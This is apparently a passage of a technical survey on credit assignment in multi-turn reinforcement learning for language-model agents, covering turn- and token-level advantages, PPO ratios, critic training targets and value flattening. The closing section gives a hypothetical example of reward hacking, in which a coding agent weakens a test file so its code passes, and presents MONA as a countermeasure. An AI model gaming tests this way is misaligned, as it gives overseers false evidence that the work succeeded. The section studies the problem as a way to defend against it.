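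$$\hat A_{t,i}=\alpha\,\hat A_t^{\text{turn}}+(1-\alpha)\,\hat A_{t,i}^{\text{token}}$$

They use $\alpha=0.5$. With exact advantages, any $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 gives the correct policy gradient on average if the two levels discount rewards equally. This requires a turn-level discount of $\gamma^{I}$ for a response of $I$ tokens, where $\gamma$ is the token-level discount.

Under the same condition, one critic can be used at both levels, because the expected return at the start of a turn doesn't depend on whether the algorithm counts tokens or turns. HyGAE trains this critic on an average of two targets, one from the turn-level estimate and one from the token-level estimate, weighted with the same $\alpha$. For a token in the middle of a response, it extends the turn-level target backwards by adding the discounted rewards between that token and the end of the turn. When Zhang and colleagues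 instead copied the turn's return unchanged to every token in the turn, training on Sokoban collapsed.

With the token discount of 0.99 used in the paper's experiments, the condition requires a turn-level discount of about 0.13 for a 200-token response, so a reward two turns away would keep less than 2% of its value. Yet the paper describes the turn-level advantage as "lightly discounted". Under the condition, the turn-level estimate can reach further only through $\lambda$, whose value the paper doesn't state. Methods that set $\gamma=1$ at both levels satisfy the condition for responses of any length.

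Zhang and colleagues also derive limits on the errors of the two estimates, and find that judging turns gives less bias and more variance. If the critic's predictions are never off by more than $e$, the bias is at most

$$e\left(1+\frac{\gamma^{I}(1-\lambda)}{1-\gamma^{I}\lambda}\right)\ \text{for turns},\qquad e\left(1+\frac{\gamma(1-\lambda)}{1-\gamma\lambda}\right)\ \text{for tokens.}$$

Only the fraction in each bracket matters, because the 1 comes from the prediction before the action, which is just a baseline. With $\gamma=0.99$, $\lambda=0.95$ and 200 tokens per response, the fraction is about 0.008 for turns and 0.83 for tokens. The corresponding limit on the variance is about 35 times higher for turns, because a turn's residual adds up the noise of 200 token residuals.

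That advantage in bias depends on the discount. At $\gamma=1$, both fractions equal 1, so the limits are the same. Ren and colleagues show more precisely that, in undiscounted episodes, the bias that matters is at most $e(1-\lambda^{k})$, where $k$ is the number of turns or tokens still to come. With two turns left and a turn-level $\lambda$ of 0.8, this is $0.36e$. With hundreds of tokens left and a token-level $\lambda$ of 0.95, it is almost $e$. So judging turns can still reduce bias, but mostly near the end of an episode.

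### A turn's average credit, corrected for each token

In a weighted mix, the token-level signal changes the credit for the response as a whole. Chen and colleagues, in VETTA, and Ren and colleagues, in a method called MPO, prevent this. They let the turn-level advantage set the average credit of the response, and use the token-level signal only to move credit between its tokens:

$$A_{t,i}=A_t^{\text{turn}}+\beta\left(A_{t,i}^{\text{local}}-\overline{A}_t^{\text{local}}\right)$$

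Here $A_{t,i}^{\text{local}}$ is the token-level signal, $\overline{A}_t^{\text{local}}$ is its average over the response, and $\beta$ (which Chen and colleagues call $\alpha$) sets the strength of the correction. The corrections in a response add up to zero. Suppose a response has three tokens, a turn advantage of 0.2 and local signals of 0.1, −0.3 and 0.5. The signals average 0.1, so with $\beta=1$ the corrections are 0, −0.4 and 0.4.

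| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn advantage alone | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Local signal alone | 0.1 | −0.3 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Equal mix, as in HyGAE | 0.15 | −0.05 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Simple sum | 0.3 | −0.1 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Turn advantage plus centred correction | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

Training now discourages the second token even though the response as a whole did well. Both papers show that, among all sets of credits with the required average, the formula gives the one closest to the scaled local signals in the least-squares sense.

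The two methods calculate the local signal differently. MPO uses one critic and no discount. It calculates the turn-level advantage with a $\lambda$ of 0.8 per turn. A second GAE calculation, with a $\lambda$ of 0.95 per token, gives the local signal and stops at the end of the response. The last token's residual still uses the critic's prediction for the next turn, so the signal includes the immediate effect of the environment's answer but nothing later.

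VETTA trains two outputs on a shared critic, one for turns and one for tokens, each with its own target. The turn-level calculation sets both $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ to 0.95, and the token-level one sets both to 1. These settings don't meet HyGAE's matching condition, but VETTA can still share a critic because the two outputs can predict different quantities.

With $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ at 1, and rewards only at the ends of responses, the token-level advantage is the observed return minus the critic's prediction before the token. Every token in a response has the same return, so centring the advantages over the response removes it. The correction is therefore the average prediction over the response minus the prediction before the token, as Chen and colleagues point out, and the outcome of the episode does not directly influence it.

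Their ALFWorld example shows why these corrections shouldn't be read as judgments of individual words. In a successful episode, the agent picks up a book with a correct command. The word "take" gets a correction of +0.18 and "from" gets −0.70, although "from" is not a mistake. Its correction is negative because the critic's prediction was above the response's average by the time the agent wrote it. The turn's advantage was 2.35, so training still made both words more likely.

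Centring also makes a token's credit depend on text written after it, because the average includes later tokens. The usual proof that a baseline doesn't bias the gradient therefore no longer applies. If the critic is exact, nothing is discounted and all responses have the same length, the formulas imply that the correction strengthens each token's average gradient without reversing it. In VETTA, the increase falls from about $\beta$ times the original gradient at the first token to zero at the last. With the $\beta$ of 3 that Chen and colleagues use on WebShop, the first tokens of a response would count almost four times as much as the last. In MPO, the increase stays between 0.9 and 1 times $\beta$ throughout a 200-token response, so the direction of the update would hardly change. Any benefit in MPO must come from less noise in the estimate or from how the two levels handle the critic's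 errors.

### One probability ratio for the whole turn

PPO's probability ratios raise the same choice of level. VETTA and HyGAE keep one ratio per token, while Turn-PPO and MPO use the ratio for the complete response, which is the product of its token ratios:

$$\rho_t(\theta)=\prod_{i=1}^{L}\rho_{t,i}(\theta)$$

A turn's ratio is the product of its token ratios, so small changes to many tokens can change it a lot. If an update makes each of 300 tokens 0.1% more likely, every token ratio is 1.001, far inside the usual clipping range of 0.8 to 1.2, but the turn's ratio is $1.001^{300}\approx1.35$, well outside that range. If half of the tokens become 0.1% more likely and the other half 0.1% less likely, the changes nearly cancel and the turn's ratio stays close to 1.

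Li and colleagues found that Turn-PPO clipped far more often than token-level PPO on Sokoban. They consider this a benefit because it stops updates on responses whose probability has already changed a lot. But it also makes clipping depend on response length. If each token's probability rises by 0.1%, a response of 183 tokens reaches the limit, while one of 50 tokens stays well below it. They mention taking the $L$-th root of the product as a remedy, which turns 1.35 back into 1.001 and removes most of the difference from token ratios.

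A shared ratio causes a problem for token corrections. If the objective multiplies every token's advantage by the same ratio, its gradient depends only on the sum of the advantages. The centred corrections add up to zero, so they would disappear. Ren and colleagues get around this by treating the ratios of the other tokens as constants:

$$\tilde\rho_{t,i}(\theta)=\rho_{t,i}(\theta)\;\mathrm{sg}\Big[\prod_{j\neq i}\rho_{t,j}(\theta)\Big]$$

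The stop-gradient operator, sg, leaves a number unchanged but makes the program treat it as a constant when calculating gradients. In the 300-token example, the ratio is 1.35 for every token, but its gradient comes only from that token's own log-probability, weighted by 1.35. Multiplying the ratio by the token's own advantage then preserves the corrections.

Clipping now affects tokens in the same response differently. Suppose the response from the earlier example, whose tokens have credits of 0.2, −0.2 and 0.6, has become 35% more likely. With a clipping range of 0.2, training no longer pushes up the probabilities of the first and third tokens, whose credit is positive, but it still pushes down the probability of the second.

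The theoretical case for complete-turn ratios is based on PPO's evaluation of a new actor on text generated by the old one. A token ratio corrects for the difference in how the two actors choose the next token, but this correction is based on the assumption that the new actor would have written the same text up to that point. The assumption becomes less accurate with each token in a response. A complete-turn ratio corrects for the whole response at once.

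Ren and colleagues use this to derive a lower bound on how much an update improves the expected reward. They limit the KL divergence between the old and new actors, which measures how much their probability distributions differ. Let $\Delta$ be the limit for a complete response, and let rewards lie between 0 and 1. If an episode has $T+1$ turns and the advantages are exact, the improvement is at least the gain in the training objective minus $T(T+1)\Delta$ when the objective uses turn ratios. With token ratios and responses of up to $L$ tokens, the lower bound falls by a further $(T+1)(L-1)\Delta$.

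For 20 turns of 200 tokens, the shared penalty is $380\Delta$ and the extra one is $3{,}980\Delta$, about ten times as large. Both describe the worst case. Since the reward can't rise by more than 1, the bound guarantees nothing for token ratios unless $\Delta$ is below about 0.0002, and Ren and colleagues note that PPO's clipping doesn't enforce such a limit. They also prove that when all tokens in a response share one advantage, the two kinds of ratio give the same gradient at the first step on a batch. Any difference has to build up over later steps, and the theorem doesn't establish how large it will be in practice.

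### What comparisons between critics found

To test these choices, Ren and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model to answer questions by searching. The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly in one attempt for each of four combinations. The benchmarks are BrowseComp-Plus (difficult search questions), GAIA (a test of general assistants), and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE, expert-level questions).

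| Advantage | Probability ratio | BrowseComp-Plus | GAIA | HLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per token (PPO) | Token | 40.85 | 31.71 | 7.22 |
| Per turn | Turn | 41.80 | 34.20 | 7.88 |
| Per turn, with token correction | Token | 45.72 | 36.35 | 8.89 |
| Per turn, with token correction (full MPO) | Turn | 48.08 | 39.47 | 9.92 |

Judging turns alone raised the BrowseComp-Plus score only 0.95 points above PPO's, and that gain may not come from the advantages, because the ratios changed too. Adding the token correction raised the score another 6.28 points. With the correction in place, complete-turn ratios accounted for 2.36 points. Two token-level methods with better-trained critics, VAPO and the method of Hou and colleagues, scored 43.23 and 43.75, so they also beat the version that judges only turns. With a 30-billion-parameter model, the full method again outperformed PPO on BrowseComp-Plus,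 scoring 50.32 to PPO's 45.20.

Each number comes from the best checkpoint of a single training run, and choosing the best checkpoint favours runs whose scores fluctuate. When Ren and colleagues raised the turn-level $\lambda$ from 0.80 to 0.85, the BrowseComp-Plus score fell by 1.72 points, more than the whole difference between PPO and judging turns. Either the method is very sensitive to $\lambda$, or runs differ by a point or two by chance. The gain from the token correction is large enough to stand out from this variation, and it appears on all three benchmarks.

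Ren and colleagues chose turns as the main unit partly because the critic's predicted values varied more between turns than within them. They examined 2,048 episodes, containing 16,323 turns, from eight checkpoints of one search agent. In the median episode, differences between the turns' averages made up 89.5% of the variation in predicted value. Variation between turns exceeded variation within turns in 93.8% of episodes.

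This is weaker evidence for turns than it seems. The episodes averaged about eight turns. If a prediction drifted at random from token to token, regardless of where turns began, about seven eighths of its variance would still lie between eight equal turns, because predictions far apart in the text would differ more than neighbouring ones. The paper's other measurements are more informative about boundaries. Steps from one turn to the next accounted for 9.2% of the squared changes between neighbouring predictions. An episode has only about seven such steps among a great many tokens, so the critic does react strongly to the environment's output. But the other 90.8% occurred within responses, and the average jump at a boundary was larger than the average range within a turn in only 22.4% of episodes.

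Judging turns looks much worse in HyGAE's results. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small open vision-language model, on two grid puzzles, two kinds of navigation and a set of robot-arm tasks. The average success rate was 0.81 with token-level PPO, 0.47 with their turn-level version and 0.91 with the mix of both. Most of the gap between tokens and turns comes from three robot-arm tasks, where the turn-level version scored zero and token-level PPO scored 0.99 or 1. Without those tasks, the averages are 0.73 for tokens, 0.68 for turns and 0.87 for the mix. About four fifths of the mix's lead over token-level PPO comes from two of the ten test columns, Sokoban and street navigation in a familiar city. The street navigation column has only 32 test cases.

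Changing the weight $\alpha$ on turn-level credit gave uneven results. On Sokoban, success was 0.59 with tokens alone, 0.64 at $\alpha=0.25$, 0.83 at 0.5, 0.78 at 0.75 and 0.38 with turns alone. On the robot-arm tasks, the same five settings gave 0.98, 0.73, 1.00, 0.73 and 0.25. It's hard to see why weights of 0.25 and 0.75 would hurt there when 0.5 does not. Each robot-arm score averages four skills, so failing to learn one of them would lower a run's score by about 0.25, roughly the size of these drops.

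VETTA's tests show that the right level for the actor depends on how the critic was trained. Chen and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on WebShop with six combinations of actor level and critic training, all using token ratios. The success rate counts only perfect purchases, while the task score, from 0 to 100, gives partial credit.

| Credit for the actor | Critic's training targets | Success rate (%) | Task score |
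|---|---|---|---|
| Token | Turn and token | 67.4 | 84.9 |
| Turn | Turn and token | 59.8 | 74.5 |
| Turn + 3 × token | Turn and token | 55.0 | 79.0 |
| Turn + 3 × centred token | Turn and token | 72.8 | 83.6 |
| Token | Token | 44.8 | 56.8 |
| Turn | Turn | 68.0 | 84.5 |

When the critic learned both token-level and turn-level values, token credit scored 67.4% and turn credit 59.8%. When it learned only the kind of value the actor used, token credit scored 44.8% and turn credit 68.0%. Token credit therefore scored 22.6 points higher when the critic also learned turn-level values, even though the actor never used the turn-level predictions directly. The two outputs share most of the critic's network, so training on turn-level targets may have improved the shared representations that both outputs use.

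Centring made a clear difference here, reaching 72.8% compared with 55.0% for the plain sum. However, the comparison uses a correction three times its natural size, and at that scale the uncentred token signal can easily outweigh the turn advantage. The full method's success rate is 4.8 points higher than that of turn credit with its own critic, but its task score is slightly lower. These are single runs on 500 tasks, so a success rate near 70% has a standard error of about 2 points, not counting variation between training runs.

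The strength of the correction, $\beta$, also has to fit the task. In separate evaluations on WebShop, success rose from 59.7% with $\beta=1$ to 65.7% with 2 and 73.8% with 3. On ALFWorld, it fell from 91.9% to 89.1% and 79.8% over the same settings. Chen and colleagues suggest that household actions in ALFWorld give clear signs of progress at each turn, while the wording of a search matters more in WebShop. They set $\beta$ to 1 for ALFWorld, 3 for WebShop and 0.25 for ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science tasks. Using 1 for WebShop would have put their result below that of turn credit alone.

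Hou and colleagues report that their token-level critic with skip-observation GAE outperformed a critic with one value per turn. They trained a 30-billion-parameter model on software repair and on mathematics with a Python tool. These tasks differ from a web shop or a puzzle because the model could use up to 128,000 tokens per episode, and in mathematics much of the work happens in the reasoning between tool calls. A single advantage shared by thousands of reasoning tokens can't separate the useful ones from the rest, which may be why token-level values worked better.

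### Two opposite results on Sokoban

VETTA's and HyGAE's results contradict each other most directly on Sokoban. Both papers started from Qwen2.5-VL-3B and evaluated on 128 boards. Judging turns instead of tokens more than doubled the success rate in VETTA's tests but lowered it by about a third in HyGAE's.

| | VETTA's tests | HyGAE's tests |
|---|---|---|
| Success when judging tokens | 35.4% (sparse rewards), 29.2% (dense) | 59% |
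| Success when judging turns | 78.1% (sparse), 78.7% (dense) | 38% |
| Success when combining them | 84.9% (sparse), 80.7% (dense) | 83% |
| Maximum number of turns | 15 | 3 |
| Rewards | 10 for success; the dense version adds step costs and rewards for box positions | Dense, plus 0.5 per turn for correct format |
| Critic's targets in "Turn-PPO" | One per turn | The turn's return, extended to every token |
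| Ratios in "Turn-PPO" | Complete response | Token |

Chen and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both call their turn-level baseline Turn-PPO, but the algorithms differ. Chen and colleagues follow the method of Li and colleagues, with complete-response ratios. Zhang and colleagues cite a different paper for the name, and their baseline is HyGAE with $\alpha=1$. It gives the actor turn-level advantages but still trains the critic at every token and keeps token ratios.

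HyGAE's baseline may have failed because of how its critic learned, rather than because the actor received one advantage per turn. Dense rewards are an unlikely cause, because VETTA's turn-level result was nearly the same with sparse and dense rewards. Token ratios don't seem to be enough to cause the failure either, since turn credit with token ratios reached 68.0% on WebShop when the critic trained only on turns. The critic's targets are a more likely cause. In the same WebShop experiment, turn credit fell to 59.8% when the critic also had to learn token-level values, and HyGAE's own training collapsed with a slightly different way of copying turn returns to tokens.

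The number of turns also matters. An episode of at most three turns has at most two boundaries between turns, so sharing credit among them has little to offer, but there is much more to gain with 15 turns. The value of $\lambda$ could also change which method does better, since 0.95 per token would nearly isolate the turns from each other in either version of the puzzle, but neither paper states the $\lambda$ of its token-level baseline. Li and colleagues also found that judging each turn worked better than judging each token on a text version of Sokoban, using complete-response ratios.

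Chance may account for part of the conflict. Zhang and colleagues compared several training runs on Sokoban and report a success rate of 0.58 ± 0.21 for token-level PPO and 0.82 ± 0.07 for HyGAE. If ± 0.21 is typical of single-level methods, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 0.30. The gap of 0.21 against turns in their tests is smaller than this standard deviation. The gaps of 0.43 and 0.49 in favour of turns in VETTA's tests are about one and a half times the standard deviation, and they come from separately trained agents. Chen and colleagues report margins of 1 to 4 points with their scores, but these don't cover the variation between training runs because they come from running the same trained model with three random seeds. On Sokoban, the evidence for judging turns is stronger than the evidence against it, at least when the agent has 15 turns to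 solve the puzzle.

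## What the critic is trained to predict when episodes are long

The critic's training targets may explain part of the disagreement over Sokoban. They matter more as episodes get longer, because over thousands of tokens, observed returns and bootstrapped targets can train the critic to predict very different values.

### Observed returns and bootstrapped targets

Suppose an episode has a single reward $R$ at the end and no discount, and $n$ more states follow $s_t$. The critic's usual target, its old prediction plus the GAE advantage, then equals

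$$\hat G_t=(1-\lambda)\sum_{k=1}^{n}\lambda^{k-1}\,V_{\mathrm{old}}(s_{t+k})+\lambda^{n}R$$

With $\lambda=1$, the target is the observed return. With a smaller $\lambda$, the target is less noisy but depends more on the critic's own predictions. Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) point out in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* that the reward's share of the target shrinks quickly as the number of remaining tokens grows. At a token-level $\lambda$ of 0.95, it is 0.6% when 100 tokens remain, and the critic's predictions make up the rest.

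Errors in those predictions spread to the predictions for earlier turns. For example, suppose an agent in a four-turn episode succeeds 20% of the time from every state, and the critic predicts this correctly except before turn 4, where it predicts 0.8. The table shows what happens with $\lambda=0$ if each update fits the average targets exactly.

| | Before turn 1 | Before turn 2 | Before turn 3 | Before turn 4 |
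|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial predictions | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| After update 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| After update 2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| After update 3 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| After update 4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The real rewards correct the last state's value immediately, but by then the error has passed to the state before it. Until the error reaches the start of the episode, some turn gets undeserved credit for leading to the overvalued state, and the next turn gets undeserved blame. With $\lambda=0.8$, the first update spreads smaller errors over all the earlier turns, raising their targets by 0.12, 0.10 and 0.08, from the latest to the earliest. With $\lambda=1$, the error doesn't change the earlier targets.

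Returns are safe in this sense because their noise does not move the best prediction. For any state, the expected squared error splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(V(s)-G)^2\big]=\big(V(s)-V^\pi(s)\big)^2+\mathrm{Var}(G\mid s)$$

Here $V^\pi(s)$ is the true value under the current actor. The variance does not depend on the critic, so the true value still minimises the loss.

The noise slows learning, though. With an all-or-nothing reward, every state in a successful episode is labelled 1, including states from which the agent usually fails, and every state in a failed episode is labelled 0. All the labels in an episode share the same noise, so it doesn't average out within the episode. A batch of 128 episodes may contain millions of tokens but only 128 outcomes. Estimating a success rate near 50% with a standard error of 5 percentage points takes 100 outcomes from comparable states.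 An agent's exact history rarely recurs, so the critic has to generalise from similar ones.

At a state with a 50% chance of success, a critic whose prediction is off by 0.1 has an expected squared error of 0.26, of which 0.25 is noise. At a state with a 95% chance, the noise is only about 0.05. *EasyPPO* (2026) identifies this uneven noise as a source of instability because it can dominate the size of the critic's gradients. The method adjusts the critic's regression for the noise, and its tests included multi-turn search.

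### Separate lambdas for the critic and the actor

The actor may need a smaller $\lambda$ than the critic. Yuan and colleagues conclude from their experiments that noisy targets harm regression less than they harm policy gradients. Their method, VC-PPO, therefore runs GAE twice on the same predictions, with $\lambda=1$ for the critic's targets and a smaller $\lambda$, 0.95 by default, for the actor's advantages. It also trains the critic before the actor's training begins.

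The experiment trained a 32-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics and tested it on problems from the AIME, a US mathematics competition. With the critic's $\lambda$ fixed at 1, accuracy was 34.3% for an actor $\lambda$ of 0.9, 41.3% for 0.95, 41.9% for 0.99 and 29.4% for 1. Some bootstrapping in the actor's advantages therefore raised accuracy by up to 12.5 percentage points.

The evidence about the critic is less clear. In the paper's ablation, removing the separate lambdas lowered accuracy from 41.9% to 29.4%. But the results match those of the run with both lambdas at 1 on three of the four reported measures, so the ablation seems to have changed only the actor's $\lambda$. *VAPO* (Yue, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by largely the same team at ByteDance, provides better evidence. Removing the separate lambdas there lowered the AIME score from 60 to 33. *VAPO* attributes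 the drop to the decay of the reward signal, which implies that the shared $\lambda$ was below 1.

Yuan and colleagues also argue that the actor can use a smaller $\lambda$ with any critic without adding bias, but their derivation removes only the prediction made before the action. Ren and colleagues work out what the later predictions contribute. If $e_{t+k}$ is the critic's error $k$ steps after the action, the estimate is off by

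$$(1-\lambda)\sum_{k\ge1}\lambda^{k-1}\,\mathbb{E}\big[e_{t+k}\mid s_t,a_t\big]$$

apart from the harmless baseline term. Training the critic on returns can make these errors smaller, but unless $\lambda$ is 1, the actor inherits whatever remains.

### A lambda that grows with length

The length-dependent $\lambda$ that Hou and colleagues use for agents comes from VAPO, which makes the reach of the actor's GAE, $1/(1-\lambda)$, proportional to the length $l$ of the response:

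$$\lambda=1-\frac{1}{\alpha l}$$

VAPO sets $\alpha$ to 0.05, so the reach is always one twentieth of the response, while Hou and colleagues set it to 1.5. The choice of $\alpha$ makes an enormous difference for an episode in which the agent writes 10,000 tokens:

| Actor's setting | λ | Reach in tokens | Weight of the last residual at the first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0.95 | 20 | Practically 0 |
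| VAPO, α = 0.05 | 0.998 | 500 | 0.000000002 |
| Hou and colleagues, α = 1.5 | 0.99993 | 15,000 | 0.51 |
| No bootstrapping | 1 | Unlimited | 1 |

With VAPO's setting, early tokens still get nearly all their credit from the critic. Hou and colleagues bootstrap much less, so their actor relies more on the observed outcome. In *VAPO*, removing the length-adaptive $\lambda$ lowered the AIME score from 60 to 45. Three repeats of the full method peaked at 60 to 61, so the 15-point drop is unlikely to be chance.

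Both techniques come from work on single long responses, mostly to mathematics problems. Hou and colleagues applied both to multi-turn training, including software repair with up to 300 turns. Ren and colleagues adopted only the critic's $\lambda$ of 1 and kept fixed values of $\lambda$ for the actor. *T1* (2026), which trains agents to work in a computer terminal, sets $\lambda$ and $\gamma$ to 1 throughout, so its critic is only a baseline. *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (August 2026) also combines return targets with a length-adaptive $\lambda$, but its evidence comes only from mathematics and answers graded against rubrics.

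The ablations by Hou and colleagues and by Ren and colleagues don't vary the critic's $\lambda$, so the main evidence for training on returns is still mathematical. That argument is also weaker for critics that predict once per turn. With a turn-level $\lambda$ of 0.95 and ten turns to go, the reward still makes up 60% of the target. The argument is strong again with 64 turns to go, when the reward makes up only about 4%.

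### Value flattening

Training on returns can leave the critic with another defect, which *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* (Li, Yan and colleagues, September 2026) calls value flattening. The critic's predictions barely change within a response, even when the true chance of success rises or falls sharply.

The researchers found this in a 4-billion-parameter model they trained on mathematics with $\gamma=\lambda=1$. To estimate the true values, they stopped each of 64 responses at 19 points and let the actor finish it 128 to 256 times from each point. The success rate often changed a lot from one point to the next, but the critic's estimate barely changed and sometimes moved in the wrong direction.

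Li, Yan and colleagues propose two causes. The first follows from giving every token the same target. For a response of $T$ tokens with predictions $v_t$ and average prediction $\bar v$, the loss is

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}(v_t-R)^2=(\bar v-R)^2+\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}(v_t-\bar v)^2$$

The second term penalises any variation in the predictions. If a successful response has the predictions 0.4, 0.7 and 0.5, the loss is 0.233, and variation accounts for 0.016 of it. Predicting their average every time would remove that 0.016.

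The formula is exact, but it can't explain flattening by itself, because over many episodes accurate predictions still have the lowest loss. In the bed example, the results page has a value of 0.5, and the next page has a value of either 0.8 or 0.2. Predicting these values accurately gives an average loss of 0.205 over the results page and the next page, while predicting 0.5 for both gives 0.25. Flattening must therefore also involve limited data, imperfect training or a model that can't represent the values well.

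The second proposed cause is redundancy. Neighbouring states differ by one token, so the critic represents them similarly and their gradients point in similar directions. Training on all of them pushes their predictions up or down together. Li, Yan and colleagues measured this similarity and found that it falls as tokens get further apart.

They also tested the effect in FrozenLake, a small game in which an agent crosses a grid to a goal without falling into holes. The value of a cell is the probability of reaching the goal from it, so they could compare the critic's predictions with the true values. As they enlarged the grid, the predictions became smoother and less accurate. But they kept the training settings the same, so the critic may have had too little experience of each cell in the larger grids.

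Their remedy, SP3O (sparse PPO), trains the critic at only three points in each response, 30%, 60% and 90% of the way through. Responses of at least 6,144 tokens get a fourth point at 95%. The critic still makes a prediction at every token, and the actor's objective stays the same. The error in how values change within a response fell by 36%, 11% and 21% at the three main points. The actor improved too, as the average accuracies show:

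| Model and benchmarks | PPO | GRPO | SP3O |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters, mathematics | 37.6% | 39.3% | 45.6% |
| 4 billion parameters, other reasoning | 52.0% | 56.4% | 59.3% |
| 8 billion parameters, mathematics | 48.5% | 47.9% | 50.5% |
| 8 billion parameters, other reasoning | 64.4% | 64.9% | 66.4% |

SP3O's gains over PPO were large for the smaller model and about 2 points for the larger one. It worked best with three to eight training points per response. With 16 or 64, its performance dropped almost to PPO's level.

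One ablation casts doubt on the explanation. With three randomly placed points, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 36.6% on mathematics, slightly below ordinary PPO. Random points reduce the variance penalty just as much as fixed ones, and they are usually far apart too (the closest two are an eighth of the response apart on average), so neither proposed cause readily explains why fixed positions did so much better. Training near the end does matter, since adding the fourth point for long responses raised accuracy from 44.1% to 45.6% and cut the rate of repetitive output from 18.3% to 1.1%.

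How much flattening harms the actor depends on the actor's $\lambda$. If the critic predicts the same value throughout, every residual is zero until the reward arrives. With $\lambda=1$, all tokens then get the same advantage, much as in GRPO. With a smaller $\lambda$, tokens nearer the end get more of the credit. For example, with the $\lambda$ that VAPO sets for 10,000 tokens, a token 500 places before the end gets 37% of the last token's credit, and the early tokens get almost none.

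All of the language-model tests used single responses to reasoning questions, with no tools and no observations.

### Flat values within an agent's turn

Agent critics show a similar pattern. In the search agent that Ren and colleagues examined, most of the variation in the critic's predicted values was between turns, and in some plots the values stay nearly constant within a turn and then jump.

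The task could produce this pattern, because a search agent learns nothing new from outside while it writes a query, so its chance of success may hardly change until the results arrive. Training could also produce it, because this critic was trained to predict the same final reward at every token, the setup in which Li, Yan and colleagues found flattening. A page of search results changes the critic's input far more than one extra token does, so the critic could react to new pages and still miss a mistake in the agent's own reasoning.

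A researcher could distinguish the two explanations by stopping the agent at several points within a turn, letting it finish the episode many times from each point, and comparing the success rates with the critic's predictions. If the success rates are also flat within turns, the critic is right. If they drop when the agent chooses a bad query but the predictions don't, the critic has the same failure. Ren and colleagues did not make this comparison. A first check that needs less compute would be to replace the right colour in a command with a wrong one and see whether the prediction falls before the environment responds.

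### How to check a critic

The usual summary of a critic's quality is explained variance, which Hou and colleagues define as

$$\mathrm{EV}=1-\frac{\mathrm{Var}(R-V(s))}{\mathrm{Var}(R)}$$

Explained variance is 1 when the critic predicts every return perfectly, 0 when it predicts a constant, and negative when its errors vary more than the returns do. It is good for detecting gross failures. In trial runs with a 27-billion-parameter model, *T1* reports an explained variance of −39 when the critic's learning rate was 10 times the actor's, which means the variance of the errors was 40 times that of the returns. Doubling the critic's learning rate raised the explained variance to +0.11.

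Scores between 0 and 1 are harder to interpret, because even a critic that outputs every true value can't predict chance variation in the outcome. In the bed example, such a critic has an explained variance of 0 on the results page, where the value is always 0.5, and 0.36 on the product pages, where the value is 0.8 or 0.2. If the actor becomes more consistent, the score can rise even if the critic doesn't improve.

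For this reason, comparing explained variance across training methods can mislead. Ren and colleagues found that it was higher late in training with MPO than with PPO, although both critics trained on returns. They warn that each critic was measured on its own actor's episodes, and one actor's episodes may be more predictable than the other's. Testing both critics on the same episodes wouldn't solve this, because each critic has learned the values of a different actor.

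Explained variance also misses two kinds of error. Adding 0.3 to every prediction leaves it unchanged, because a constant has no variance. It can also be high when the critic's prediction never changes during an episode. Suppose the agent succeeds at half of the tasks 90% of the time and at the other half 10% of the time. A critic that recognises the type of task from the prompt and predicts its success rate at every turn scores 0.64. In the experiments of Li, Yan and colleagues, PPO's critic got better at distinguishing successful responses from failed ones while its predictions varied less within each response.

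Checking calibration by stage catches the constant error. The check groups states by turn number and predicted value, then compares each group's average prediction with its actual success rate. If the critic is calibrated, about 70% of states at turn 20 with predictions near 0.7 should lead to success. In a related case, Yuan and colleagues plotted predictions against token position and found that a critic that started from a reward model gave early tokens values that were too low. This inflated those tokens' advantages and pushed the actor towards shorter answers.

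When checking a critic's calibration, grouping predictions by turn number is safer than grouping them by the fraction of the episode completed. An episode's length is known only afterwards and often depends on the outcome, so even a perfect critic could look miscalibrated when predictions are grouped by fraction. Calibration checks can also miss flattening, because a constant prediction of 0.5 can look well calibrated at every stage if the agent succeeds half the time.

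The most direct way to check a critic's accuracy is to compare its predictions with the average returns from repeated continuations of the same state. Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026) did this in *Bringing Value Models Back* for critics with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, all trained on the returns of one fixed actor. The average error was similar at every size and varied sharply across ten random seeds, which they attribute partly to limits on what a critic can compute in one pass. A falling training loss would not have shown how far these critics' predictions were from the true values.

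Such checks require many continuations. At a success rate of 50%, 128 continuations give a standard error of 4.4 percentage points, and 256 give 3.1. Checking 64 responses at 19 points each, as Li, Yan and colleagues did, therefore takes between about 156,000 and 311,000 continuations. For agents, each continuation may also involve many more turns, and the environment must return to exactly the same state. In WebShop, replaying the earlier actions restores that state because the pages are deterministic, but restoring it on a live website may be impossible.

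### Credit for exploiting a flawed reward

These checks don't show whether the reward measures the right thing. The critic predicts the recorded reward, which can differ from what the developers wanted. Suppose a coding agent weakens a test file at turn 3 and its program passes the tests at turn 40. If the weaker tests raise the chance of a reward from 30% to 90%, an accurate critic's prediction rises by 0.6 as soon as the agent edits the file, and training reinforces the edit directly. Without a critic, the final reward would still reinforce the edit, but with more noise.

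Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, cut this flow of credit between turns. MONA stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. Where ordinary training maximises the expected return, MONA replaces the later rewards with an overseer's judgment:

$$\text{ordinary: } r_t+\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k>t}\gamma^{k-t}r_k\Big]\qquad\qquad\text{MONA: } r_t+r_t^{A}$$

The approval $r_t^A$ is the overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be for the rest of the task. The agent can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways that look useful to the overseer in advance. If a trick at turn 40 brings in a high reward, none of that reward is credited to the action at turn 3.

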